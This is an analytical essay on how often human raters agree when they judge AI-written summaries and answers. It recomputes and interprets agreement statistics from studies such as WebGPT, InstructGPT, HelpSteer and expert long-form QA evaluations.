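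Alpha would also have been lower if the raters had held strong, opposite preferences. If three raters had always chosen the model's summary and three had always chosen the writer's, only 6 of the 15 pairs of raters would have agreed, and alpha would have been about −0.2. The measured value is consistent with weaker preferences, or with raters who saw little difference between two decent summaries and chose almost at random.

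*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence of personal leanings. Crowd workers scored summaries from 1 to 5 without seeing the article, and also scored how well summaries covered the article's important content. Among four workers who had each done about 20 examples, a worker's coverage score correlated at 0.40 with the same worker's score without the article, but at only 0.19 with the average coverage score from other workers. The sample is very small, and a worker who is generally generous with scores would produce some of the correlation between their own two scores.

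Workers shared a preference for systems that wrote longer summaries, although those summaries may also have contained more of the article. Across 12 summarization systems, the correlation between a system's average summary length and its coverage score was 0.88.

### Splitting a summary into small facts

Liu and colleagues designed a protocol that relies less on raters' preferences. They take a reference summary, usually one that a news site published with the article, and break it into atomic content units, each stating a single fact. Crowd workers then mark whether each unit appears in a machine-written summary. The score is the share of units present.

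To write the units, the researchers start with the main clause of each sentence. They then add one unit for every further fact and repeat just enough of the main clause to make it understandable. The clear summary of the guard story ends with a sentence that says, in slightly different words, that tourist David Meadwell recorded the fall outside Buckingham Palace on Thursday afternoon. If this were the reference, the rules would give roughly these units:

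- David Meadwell recorded the fall.
- David Meadwell is a tourist.
- The fall happened outside Buckingham Palace.
- The fall happened on Thursday afternoon.

The muddled summary calls Meadwell a holidaymaker and says that he recorded the event outside the palace, but leaves out the day. It contains three of the four units, so it scores 0.75. The repetitive summary mentions neither Meadwell nor the day. It refers to a "buckingham palace guard", and two raters could disagree about whether that places the fall outside the palace, but they would still agree on the other three units.

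Alpha was 0.75 for these yes-or-no judgments and 0.76 for the resulting summary scores. When workers from the same pool scored summaries from 1 to 5, alpha was only 0.27 for similarity to the reference and 0.22 for coverage of the article. The 0.27 is the fairer comparison because those workers also saw the reference. Most of the gain in agreement therefore seems to come from replacing one broad score with many narrow questions, although the 1-to-5 scores covered fewer articles.

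The protocol also doesn't ask raters to divide sentences into units or decide which facts are important. Liu and colleagues wrote all the units, so the agreement figure excludes any disagreement about how to divide a sentence, and the reference summary determines which facts are important. Agreement is much lower when raters judge importance themselves. In *Artemis* (2020), which describes a method for collecting summaries, judges chose which sentences of a document belonged in its summary, with an alpha of 0.46. On ten of the documents, the method's developers and trained judges agreed with a kappa of 0.43.

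Raters agree closely when they count units, but the counts can also favor summaries that raters like less. Among the four systems Liu and colleagues compared, GPT-3 had the highest average score for coverage of the article, 3.76, but its summaries contained the smallest share of the reference's units, 27 percent. The reference summaries scored 2.94, below all four systems. Liu and colleagues warn that workers may have rewarded a style they liked regardless of the article, and recommend that evaluators define which quality they want to measure. But the reference is one writer's choice of what matters, and readers may have good reasons to prefer a different one. The researchers acknowledge that the reference may not be the right standard.

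Matching units from the reference also misses errors, such as the muddled summary's claim that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". To find such errors, raters have to split the summary they are judging and check each part against the source.

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, did this with summaries of about 200 words. They first surveyed earlier work and found that of 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries, only 12 reported agreement between raters. They then had three freelancers judge every clause in 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Each clause was either supported by the source or not, and a summary's score was the percentage of supported clauses. The researchers compared these scores with ratings of whole summaries, measuring how far the three raters' scores for the same summary typically spread on a 100-point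 scale (the standard deviation):

| Material | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

For the stories, the ratings of whole summaries came from an earlier study, so different people gave the two kinds of judgment.

Some of this reduction would occur even if raters often disagreed about individual clauses, because errors partly cancel when a score averages many judgments. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each rater misjudges one in ten at random. Two raters would agree on only 82 percent of the clauses, but their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, nearly the same as the figure for the stories. When Krishna and colleagues used only a random half of each summary's clauses, the spread rose by 30 to 40 percent. Halving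 the number of independent judgments would by itself raise it by 41 percent. This comparison is rough because each rater's half contained different clauses, which also adds to the spread.

In another experiment, the researchers planted errors, such as a wrong name or an added negation, in 50 clauses from human-written summaries and mixed them with 50 correct ones. Raters judged single clauses correctly 93 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. Two people who are each right 93 percent of the time, and who make mistakes independently, would agree on 87 percent of the clauses, which gives a kappa of 0.74. Occasional mistakes could therefore explain nearly all of the disagreement in this test, and they kept kappa below the conventional threshold of 0.8 even though the questions had known right answers. Highlighting the relevant passages of the story for the raters did not improve agreement.

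Judging summaries clause by clause has drawbacks. Raters took a median of about 41 seconds per clause, and most of those asked said they still had to read the whole source. The method also gives every clause equal weight, so a wrong date lowers the score as much as a wrong ending. Krishna and colleagues tested only faithfulness to the source, and they caution that their findings may not hold for coherence or the selection of content. Clause scores and whole-summary ratings ranked the systems in the same order.

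In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarize passages of a book, then summarize groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers compared two candidate summaries at a single step, so they did not have to read the entire book. The researchers estimated that collecting judgments on whole books directly would cost more than 50 times as much per comparison.

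Dividing the task makes each judgment smaller, but it also means labelers can miss the same omissions. At the upper levels, they judge a summary against other summaries written by the model. If one of these leaves out a turning point in the plot, two labelers may agree on which summary is better without either noticing the omission. Wu and colleagues report that the finished summaries often omitted important details or missed the broader context.

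### Physicians rating summaries of patient records

In medicine, raters need professional knowledge to decide whether a summary is accurate and useful. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a team led from the University of Wisconsin designed and tested a rating form for AI summaries of patient records. Each summary covered the notes from three to five earlier visits and was meant for a doctor about to see the patient for the first time. GPT-4o wrote half of the 200 summaries, and two smaller models wrote the rest. To get a wide range of quality, the researchers told the smaller models, and sometimes GPT-4o, to make errors or leave things out.

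Five junior and two senior physicians rated the summaries. Before starting, they trained on three cases that senior colleagues had already scored, asked questions and raised disagreements during practice days, and then rated three more cases on their own. For each summary, they scored eight qualities on a scale, including accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness, and answered a yes-or-no question about stigmatizing language. Junior physicians typically needed about 11 minutes per summary.

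The researchers report overall agreement in these ratings as an intraclass correlation of 0.87, which they call strong, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58, which they call moderate.

### Why the intraclass correlation is higher than alpha

An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the summaries, as opposed to differences between the raters. Let V be the variance between summaries and E the variance due to disagreement among raters. For the scores of a single rater, the ICC is

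V / (V + E)

The Wisconsin team used a different form, called ICC(3,k), which gives the reliability of the average score from k raters. Averaging cancels some of the disagreement, so E shrinks by a factor of k:

V / (V + E/k)

If V is 1 and E is 0.77, a single rater has an ICC of 0.56 and the average of five raters has an ICC of 0.87. The second figure is higher because averaging five ratings reduces error. The individual raters are equally reliable in both cases.

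Alpha describes how closely individual raters agree, so it should be near the single-rater ICC. If R is the ICC for the average of five raters, the formula gives R / (5 − 4R) as the ICC for one. Assuming the overall ICC of 0.867 is also based on five raters, the single-rater ICC is 0.57, almost exactly the reported alpha. The table repeats the conversion for each quality.

| Quality | ICC, average of five | ICC, one rater (converted) | Alpha |
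|---|---|---|---|
| Cited (has appropriate citations) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Succinct | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Thorough | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Organized | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Accurate | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Useful | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Synthesized (shows an understanding of the patient) | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensible | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Most of the small differences that remain probably arise because this form of the ICC ignores constant differences between raters. If one physician always scores exactly one point lower than another, their ICC is still perfect, but alpha counts each one-point difference as disagreement. The synthesis scores don't fit this pattern. Physicians first had to say whether the notes contained anything for the summary to synthesize, and they were unanimous on only 8.5 percent of 117 summaries, so some synthesis ratings may be missing.

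The relevant figure depends on how many people will judge each summary. A hospital that averages the scores of five physicians can rely on the higher one. If one physician checks each summary, the lower one, 0.58, applies, and it is also the figure to compare with the alphas from the news studies. Even 0.58 may overstate agreement, since six of the eight qualities have a lower alpha. Pooling all the qualities probably raises the overall figure because physicians agree that the summaries were mostly easy to understand but only moderately useful. Pooling direct and evasive replies had a similar effect in Artstein's coherence example.

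Both statistics also depend on how much the summaries differ. No summary received the lowest score for comprehensibility, and most scores were 4 or 5, so V was small and even slight disagreements between physicians made up a large part of the variation. The low alpha of 0.15 does not mean that they often gave very different scores. For other qualities, the deliberately flawed summaries increased V. If a hospital used only one good model and V fell by half, the single-rater ICC in the example above would drop from 0.56 to 0.39, even if the physicians rated just as carefully.

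## Answers from early AI assistants: contractors against researchers

A rater can check a summary against its source text, but an answer to an open question has none, so the rater must know the subject, look it up or go by how the answer reads. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem in 2021 and 2022, when they began training models to answer a wide range of questions and requests. Those models are long obsolete, but three studies from those years show how often contractors agreed with each other or with the researchers who hired them.

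### WebGPT: judging support instead of truth

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI built WebGPT, a model that searched the web, saved passages as references and wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited them. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Most of the 56 contractors had a university degree, and the researchers paid them by the hour. Applicants first did a few hours of paid trial work, which the researchers checked by hand.

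For each pair of answers, a labeler followed seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark how well supported each claim in the answer is, and how relevant.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they do support, and on coherence.
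7. Weigh everything and say which answer is more useful overall.

A comparison took about ten minutes on average. The instructions roughly ranked the criteria for the last step, with unsupported information first, whether the answer dealt with the core question second, and irrelevant material usually last. OpenAI's instructions for the 2020 summaries set no fixed rules for such trade-offs.

The researchers did about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeler. Labelers agreed with researchers 74 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent of the time, with a tie against a preference counted as 50 percent agreement. These similar rates suggest that labelers had learned the researchers' standard about as well as they shared one among themselves. It is less clear how much the seven steps contributed, because for most of the project labelers had to complete all of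 them on only a tenth of the comparisons. On the rest, only the final rating was required.

Labelers judged whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge, rather than whether it was true. Suppose an answer claims that a swear word became offensive only in the 18th century. Without references, one labeler may trust the confident tone, while another searches the web and finds a page that contradicts the claim. With a reference, both read the same passage and only have to decide whether it backs the claim. Nakano and colleagues argue that judging support makes labelers agree more often, because it is easier to write a clear procedure for judging support than for judging truth. They published no agreement rate for the same answers without references, so the size of the effect is unknown.

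Both labelers are likely to miss some errors. WebGPT's false statements were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources, and the researchers found that labelers had trouble spotting subtle ones. The source itself can also be wrong. When asked whether people who dream of something and make a wish will succeed, WebGPT answered that thought alone can make a wish come true, and it quoted an unreliable source. A labeler would probably catch that error when rating the source, but would probably miss a mistake in a page on a technical subject.

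Nakano and colleagues also warn that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that labelers will find convincing, even when those references give a one-sided picture. Two labelers who see the same references have no reason to disagree about them.

### InstructGPT: labelers who supplied no training data

Labelers for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, judged a much wider mix of material. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used requests that OpenAI's customers had typed into a test page. About 46 percent asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement, 12 percent were open questions, and 4 percent asked for a summary.

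OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. As part of the test, candidates ranked several outputs for the same request, and the researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own rankings. In the real task, labelers ranked four to nine outputs per request from best to worst, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI encouraged ties when two outputs seemed equally good.

These training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same companies, who took no screening test and produced no training data. These held-out labelers agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3 percent of the time.

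The held-out labelers matter because the training labelers both supplied the training data and judged the finished model. A model that had only learned those 40 people's preferences would still do well with them. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did, so the improvement was not limited to the people whose data trained it.

The researchers also split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labelers in their training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the left-out group, so most of what they had learned applied to other labelers too. The test was still narrow, because all the labelers worked for the same vendors on the same kind of task. Ouyang and colleagues describe the resulting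 model as aligned with the preferences of a particular group, which were influenced by the instructions and the setting of a paid job.

Oddly, the unscreened group agreed more, though screening for agreement with the researchers should have had the opposite effect. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the gap, which is too large to be sampling error alone. The two groups may have compared different outputs. In OpenAI's tests, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. If two people each favored InstructGPT 85 percent of the time and shared no further judgment about individual outputs, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75 percent, of such pairs. Pairs of outputs from the same model lack this source of agreement.

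The labelers' instructions also changed, from prioritizing helpfulness while producing training data to prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If one group's rate came mainly from training data and the other's from evaluations, the groups were also judging by different priorities.

As in the 2020 summary project, most comparisons had only one labeler, so the training data rarely show where labelers would have disagreed. Labelers also had to guess what a customer wanted using only the text of the request, a source of disagreement that raters of news summaries don't face.

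### Anthropic: letting crowdworkers define the words

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave raters much less guidance in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wanted to test training methods, not prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and mostly let crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit".

Each crowdworker chatted with a model and asked for help with any task that involved text. At every turn the model offered two responses, and the crowdworker chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response.

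The researchers looked at the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80 percent of the early data and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select people by how well their choices agreed with anyone else's. They hoped that a large and diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

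Researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The table compares this with the figures from the two OpenAI studies. The corrected values assume that the two options are equally likely.

| Study | Raters compared | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Researcher and labeler | 74% | 0.48 |
| WebGPT | Two labelers | 73% | 0.46 |
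| InstructGPT | Two training labelers | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Two held-out labelers | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic | Researcher and crowdworker | about 63% | 0.26 |

The Anthropic figure comes from about 320 comparisons, so its standard error is a little under 3 points, too small to explain the gap with WebGPT's 74 percent. Bai and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were harder than usual, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. But they had already removed comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should have raised agreement.

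Leaving the words undefined probably lowered agreement. If someone asks whether to accept a job offer, one response might recommend accepting it and give reasons, while another first asks about salary and commuting. Instructions could settle which is more helpful. Without them, each person applies their own idea, and crowdworkers never hear from the researchers who disagree with them. The 63 percent is therefore closer to a measure of how much the two groups agreed before anyone taught them a common standard.

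Some of the disagreement had causes other than different ideas of helpfulness. The researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts, and crowdworkers often preferred responses with links that did not work. A researcher who tried the link might well choose the other response. Crowdworkers also knew what they wanted from each request because they had written it, while researchers were reading someone else's conversation.

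The largest reward model, trained only on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Individual mistakes partly cancel out in training, so some of the disagreement between crowdworkers and researchers was probably due to carelessness or chance. Bai and colleagues don't report how often two crowdworkers agreed with each other, which would help show how much.

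### Agreement after removing the outliers

Some later datasets seem to show far higher agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons of AI responses that NVIDIA collected for training reward models. More than 6,400 people took part. Those who judged science and mathematics questions had a relevant degree, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers. All raters marked their preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

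The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, well above the conventional threshold of 0.8. Weighted kappa squares the distance between two scores, like the alpha for the news summaries. However, the researchers calculated it after filtering the scores. Three to five people judged each comparison, and the researchers kept only the three scores closest to each other. They dropped the comparison if those three scores spanned more than two points.

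Four comparisons illustrate the effect. The first three are invented, and the last comes from the paper on an earlier dataset in the series.

| Comparison | All scores | Pairs of raters who prefer the same response | Scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3, −2, −2, −2, −1 | 10 of 10 | −2, −2, −2 |
| 2 | −2, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 6 of 10 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 | −2, −1, 1, 2, 2 | 4 of 10 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 4 | −3, −1, 2, 3 | 2 of 6 | none |

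Before filtering, 22 of the 36 pairs of raters (61 percent) prefer the same response. After filtering, all nine remaining pairs do, although no rater has changed their preference. In the third comparison, the filter removes the only two of the five raters who prefer the first response.

Filtering of this kind can produce agreement even when raters are guessing. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two responses, at least three will choose the same one, so a researcher who keeps only three matching choices will always find perfect agreement.

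Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw scores. Kappa rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three closest scores for each comparison and dropped the roughly 10 percent of comparisons with the widest splits. It rose to 0.878 when they also excluded comparisons whose average score rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. These were 22 percent of the comparisons, and the raters had disagreed about which response was better.

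The raw 0.489 is the best available guide to the 2025 figure before filtering. The specialists hired in 2025 may have agreed more often than the earlier raters, but we can't tell from the filtered figures. The 2025 paper lists the earlier dataset at 0.878 beside a count of 9,125 comparisons, which includes those that average zero. According to the 2024 paper, the value for that larger set should be 0.843.

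Kappa also depends on how much the scores vary, as alpha did for the physicians' ratings. In the 2025 dataset, kappa was 0.896 for general requests and 0.857 for requests in languages other than English. The raters of the non-English requests, who worked for a different vendor, gave fewer strong preferences, so their scores varied less. Multiplying 1 minus kappa by the variance of the preferences gives a rough measure of disagreement. The result is nearly the same for both groups, at 0.104 × 4.17 = 0.43 for general requests and 0.143 × 2.89 = 0.41 for non-English requests.

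*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper in the series, shows that better rating can bring some improvement in agreement. Raters scored the helpfulness of single responses, and weighted kappa began at 0.465. The team then clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when a request is unclear. It also kept only the three closest scores for each response and removed raters who often disagreed with the others. Kappa rose to 0.706, and to 0.791 after the team dropped the responses that still divided raters. The published figures don't separate the effect of clearer guidelines from the effect of the removals, and the team excluded about half of all ratings.

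Filtering can help when training a reward model, because a developer who wants one label per comparison can trust it more when three people gave similar scores. But filtering doesn't distinguish a careless rater from one with a different view of what makes a good answer, and the *HelpSteer2* paper acknowledges that raters may differ because of personal preference as well as misunderstanding. The kappa of 0.89 describes only the labels left after filtering, so a team that hires two new specialists should expect them to agree less.

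*Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why raters disagree, calculated agreement from individual raters' judgments. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for the MultiPref comparisons and 0.389 for the HelpSteer2 data, where each rater's preference was taken from the difference between their scores for the two responses.

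## Subject experts comparing explanatory answers

Most of the contractors who judged early AI assistants had no special knowledge of the subjects they were judging. If that caused much of their disagreement, people with a degree in the subject should agree far more often. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired such people in seven fields for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*. The study used a version of GPT-3 that is now obsolete, but the experts explained their choices in writing, so readers can see what some of the disagreements were about.

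The questions, 20 per field, came from "Explain Like I'm Five", the forum that also supplied WebGPT's questions, and from a similar forum for history. In 75 of the 140 pairs, the experts compared GPT-3's answer with a popular answer by a forum user. In the other 65, they compared a popular human answer with one that had fewer votes. They had to pick one, with no option for a tie. They also noted whether the choice was difficult and wrote a paragraph explaining it, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question.

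Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it, for example as a teacher. Xu and colleagues wanted three experts per field, but of the 35 people who did a paid trial, only 13 qualified and wanted to continue. Biology and history ended up with three experts, physics and economics with two, and chemistry, law and technology with one each. Together they made 260 judgments, but only the 80 questions in the first four fields had more than one judge.

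### Agreement in four fields

| Field | Experts | Questions on which all agreed | Agreement between two experts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Physics | 2 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Biology | 3 | 13 of 20 | 77% | 0.52 |
| History | 3 | 15 of 20 | 83% | 0.65 |

Xu and colleagues report the kappa values. The counts of unanimous questions follow from a small experiment in their appendix, which tested GPT-3 as a judge on the questions where all experts agreed. The percentages are calculated from those counts, and kappa values computed from them are within 0.02 of the reported ones.

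These panels are too small to rank the fields. If the two economists had agreed on one more question, their kappa would have been 0.50, the same as in physics. The high kappa for history may be partly due to an obvious difference in length between the answers. In the comparisons with GPT-3, the human answers to history questions averaged 356 words, several times the length of a typical GPT-3 answer, and the historians chose the human answer 76 percent of the time.

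Across all four fields, two experts agreed on about 78 percent of their shared judgments, though Xu and colleagues estimate 80 percent. WebGPT's contractors agreed 73 percent of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Because the experts' figure comes from only 80 questions, it has a standard error of about 4 points, so their real advantage over the contractors could be anywhere from near zero to about 10 points. Even with a 10-point advantage, experts would still often disagree.

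Xu and colleagues write that agreement was higher when both answers were human-written than when one came from GPT-3. They give no separate figures, and the published numbers for economics show the opposite. The two economists each judged ten pairs that included a GPT-3 answer, and 18 of their 20 judgments favored GPT-3. Since only two judgments favored the human answer, they disagreed on at most two of those pairs. They disagreed on six questions in total, so at least four of the disagreements were over two human answers. The economists therefore agreed on at least 80 percent of the pairs with a GPT-3 answer and at most 60 percent of the others. Raters who strongly prefer the same source will usually agree on pairs that include it, whichever source it is.

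### The reasons experts and contractors gave

To see what drove the choices between a model's answer and a human one, Xu and colleagues took 50 of their experts' written reasons at random, along with 50 that WebGPT's contractors had written for OpenAI. They noted which of nine qualities each reason mentioned and which ones decided the choice.

Experts mentioned factuality in 36 of the 50 reasons, and contractors mentioned it in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' reasons and 6 of the contractors'. Contractors were much more likely than experts to base their choice on conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding quality in both groups, and equally common in each.

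Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are better judges of factuality and that non-experts focus on surface qualities, which they can judge without knowing the subject. That is plausible, but the two groups also had different instructions. The experts' form asked directly about factual errors, completeness, clarity and irrelevant material, but not about conciseness or specificity. WebGPT's contractors judged whether claims were supported, not whether they were true, and could skip the written reason. The experts' reasons averaged 174 words and the contractors' 46, so the experts had more room to mention any quality.

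The two groups also judged different questions and different models. The gap in mentions of factuality is too large to be due to chance, but the gap in completeness, 12 against 6, could be.

The experts' choices are better evidence that they value fuller answers. They preferred the longer answer in 68 percent of the pairs, while the contractors did so in only 52 to 57 percent. Length is a crude measure of completeness, but this comparison does not depend on what the form asked people to write about.

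### Would a correct fact settle the disagreement?

Xu and colleagues stress that disagreement between two experts does not mean that one of them judged badly. In their view, a long answer has many qualities, and how much weight each deserves is highly subjective. One way to test this is to ask, for each disagreement, whether the two experts would still disagree if both had the correct facts.

The paper describes two disagreements in detail. In the first, the question is how a speaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. Answer B compares sound to ocean waves, where a second wave combines with the first to form a new pattern. One physicist rejected this answer because ocean waves are transverse (the water moves up and down as the wave travels forward), while sound waves are longitudinal (the air moves back and forth along the direction of travel). That physicist chose Answer A for its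 accuracy. The other chose B because the analogy was visual and easy to understand.

The two experts differ over how much technical precision a beginner's explanation needs, and no fact would settle that. The second physicist could accept that sound waves are longitudinal and still prefer B, because both kinds of wave add together in the same way, which is the point of the analogy.

The second disagreement is over two answers to a question about what toll roads are for. One economist preferred Answer B because Answer A described only one use of tolls and the question called for a broader answer. The other preferred A. Governments use tolls for several purposes, such as maintaining the road or paying for other projects, but whether someone who asks a simple question wants to hear about all of them is a matter of judgment.

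Both cases support the claim, but Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. The experts disagreed on 23 of the 80 questions, and the paper does not count how many of those disagreements depended on a fact, though other examples show that some could have. A human answer about blood clots implies that blood thinners help the body dissolve clots faster, and the expert objected that thinners cannot break clots down. A rater who missed this might well have preferred that answer and would probably change their mind on learning it.

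An expert's reasons can also rest on a doubtful fact. Asked why men go bald on top but not at the sides, GPT-3 mentioned a hormone and added that hair at the sides gets less sun. The expert preferred this answer because it covered both "hormonal and environmental causes", then noted that about 95 percent of baldness is hereditary. Sun exposure is not an accepted explanation for this pattern of hair loss. A second expert who knew that might count the extra cause as an error and choose the other answer. The two would then seem to disagree about how much completeness matters.

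Experts can also agree while both overlooking an error. Two biologists compared explanations of how a sperm cell comes to carry an X or a Y chromosome, and both chose Answer A. Answer B says that the X and Y sperm come from the second of two cell divisions, but the two chromosomes separate in the first. Neither expert mentions this error in the published excerpts. One wrote that both answers gave the same information "almost word for word" and chose A for its clearer example.

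The claim holds for the two printed disagreements but is untested for the rest. A researcher could test it by sending each disagreement back to the experts with a list of checked facts and counting how many changed their choice. If few did, most of the disagreement would come from how the experts weigh an answer's qualities. The experts also marked which choices were difficult, but Xu and colleagues don't report whether the disagreements were concentrated among those choices.

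### Marking the errors in an answer

Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts mark exactly what was wrong with each answer in HaluQuestQA, which is one way to learn why experts disagree. The dataset has 698 questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five" in the same seven fields. Each question had the forum's most popular answer and one by GPT-4, which the researchers had told to write about the same number of words.

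Three experts in each field compared the answers. All were native English speakers aged 22 to 32 with an undergraduate or graduate degree in the field. After a trial on ten questions, they highlighted every faulty passage, gave a reason, and sorted the faults into five types: a false assumption in the question, a factual error, irrelevant material, missing information, and an unhelpful example or reference. They then chose the better answer. In total they marked about 1,800 errors.

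To measure agreement, the researchers had several experts judge each question in about 15 percent of the data, or 13 to 17 questions per field. The table compares the results with those of the earlier study.

| Field | Xu and colleagues, kappa | HaluQuestQA, alpha | HaluQuestQA, GPT-4 preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.50 | 0.01 | 67% |
| Chemistry | one expert | 0.20 | 78% |
| Economics | 0.40 | 0.31 | 86% |
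| Biology | 0.52 | 0.36 | 75% |
| History | 0.65 | 0.52 | 91% |
| Technology | one expert | 0.53 | 84% |
| Law | one expert | 0.59 | 84% |
| Average | – | 0.36 | 81% |

Experts who marked errors first did not agree more on their final choices than experts in the earlier study. Alpha was lower in all four fields that both studies measured, but the individual values are very uncertain because there were so few questions per field.

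Even the average of 0.36 may overstate how well the experts agreed about individual questions, depending on how the researchers coded the choices. If they coded them as "human" and "GPT-4", chance agreement would be about 69 percent, because experts chose GPT-4 about 81 percent of the time, and an alpha of 0.36 would mean about 80 percent agreement. If they coded them as "first answer" and "second answer", which the annotation screen showed in random order, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and 0.36 would mean about 68 percent agreement. Two experts who each picked GPT-4 81 percent of the time, but otherwise chose independently, would agree about that often.

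A later experiment in the same paper suggests that the researchers used the second coding. Three annotators compared original answers with versions revised by an AI system. On one set of 50 questions, the revised answer won every comparison, and the reported agreement was 0.61. If the codes had been "original" and "revised", chance-corrected agreement could not have been above zero, because one option always won. If the researchers coded the experts' choices as they did in this experiment, most of the experts' measured agreement could come from a shared preference for GPT-4.

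The alphas in the table cover only the overall preference. Agreement on the marked errors is harder to define because the marks vary in length. On average across the five types, about 35 percent of the marks covered a phrase, 40 percent a sentence and 25 percent a longer passage. If one expert marks a phrase and another marks the whole sentence around it, researchers need a rule for whether the two marks match.

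Two experts might also notice the same problem but classify it differently. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that diet sodas can still contribute to poor health because of their artificial ingredients. The expert marked this as missing information but explained that such ingredients "do not necessarily contribute to poor health". Another expert could reasonably call the claim a factual error.

Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of identifying detailed errors, which then affects the overall preference, rather than to a failure of their evaluation. If they are right, experts who mark the same errors should usually choose the same answer, and those who mark different errors should disagree more often. The published alphas cannot confirm this because they don't include the errors experts marked. Experts may instead see the same errors but weigh them differently,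 as the two physicists did with the ocean analogy.

In the experiment with revised answers, annotators compared answers to 50 questions from each of three sources. They first judged which answer covered the question more fully and then which was better overall.

| Source of questions | More comprehensive | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| HaluQuestQA | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions | 0.86 | 0.02 |
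| ELI5, a larger set from Reddit | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The same annotators, comparing the same answers, agreed closely on which was more complete but much less on which was better. On ASQA, they mostly rated the two answers equally complete and hardly agreed on which was better. Ignorance or carelessness alone cannot explain the gap, since either would also have lowered agreement on completeness. Part of the gap probably arises because an overall judgment also includes accuracy, relevance and style, and each annotator combines these differently.

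### Judging against a reference answer

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is a test for automated judges, with 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons in English and Chinese. Every question came with a reference answer, and raters chose the response that covered more of it or called a tie.

The ten raters had studied or worked in a relevant field, or at least taken courses in it. Before starting, each had to match the researchers' labels on 90 percent of 35 practice comparisons. For each real comparison, a rater picked out the key points of the reference, checked which of them each response contained, and chose the response with more. Each comparison took about seven minutes. Two raters independently judged each one, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.65.

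A kappa of 0.65 corresponds to between 77 and 83 percent agreement, depending on how often the raters called ties. This is close to what we would expect from the entry test. Two raters who each match the correct label 90 percent of the time, and make their mistakes independently, agree on about 82 percent of comparisons, which gives a kappa between 0.63 and 0.72. The raters seem to have applied the procedure about as consistently to the real material as they did during practice. Their kappa is only a little above the roughly 0.56 that Xu and colleagues' experts reached without a reference, practice or a tie option. The two studies used different questions, answers and raters, so the difference may not come from the reference at all.

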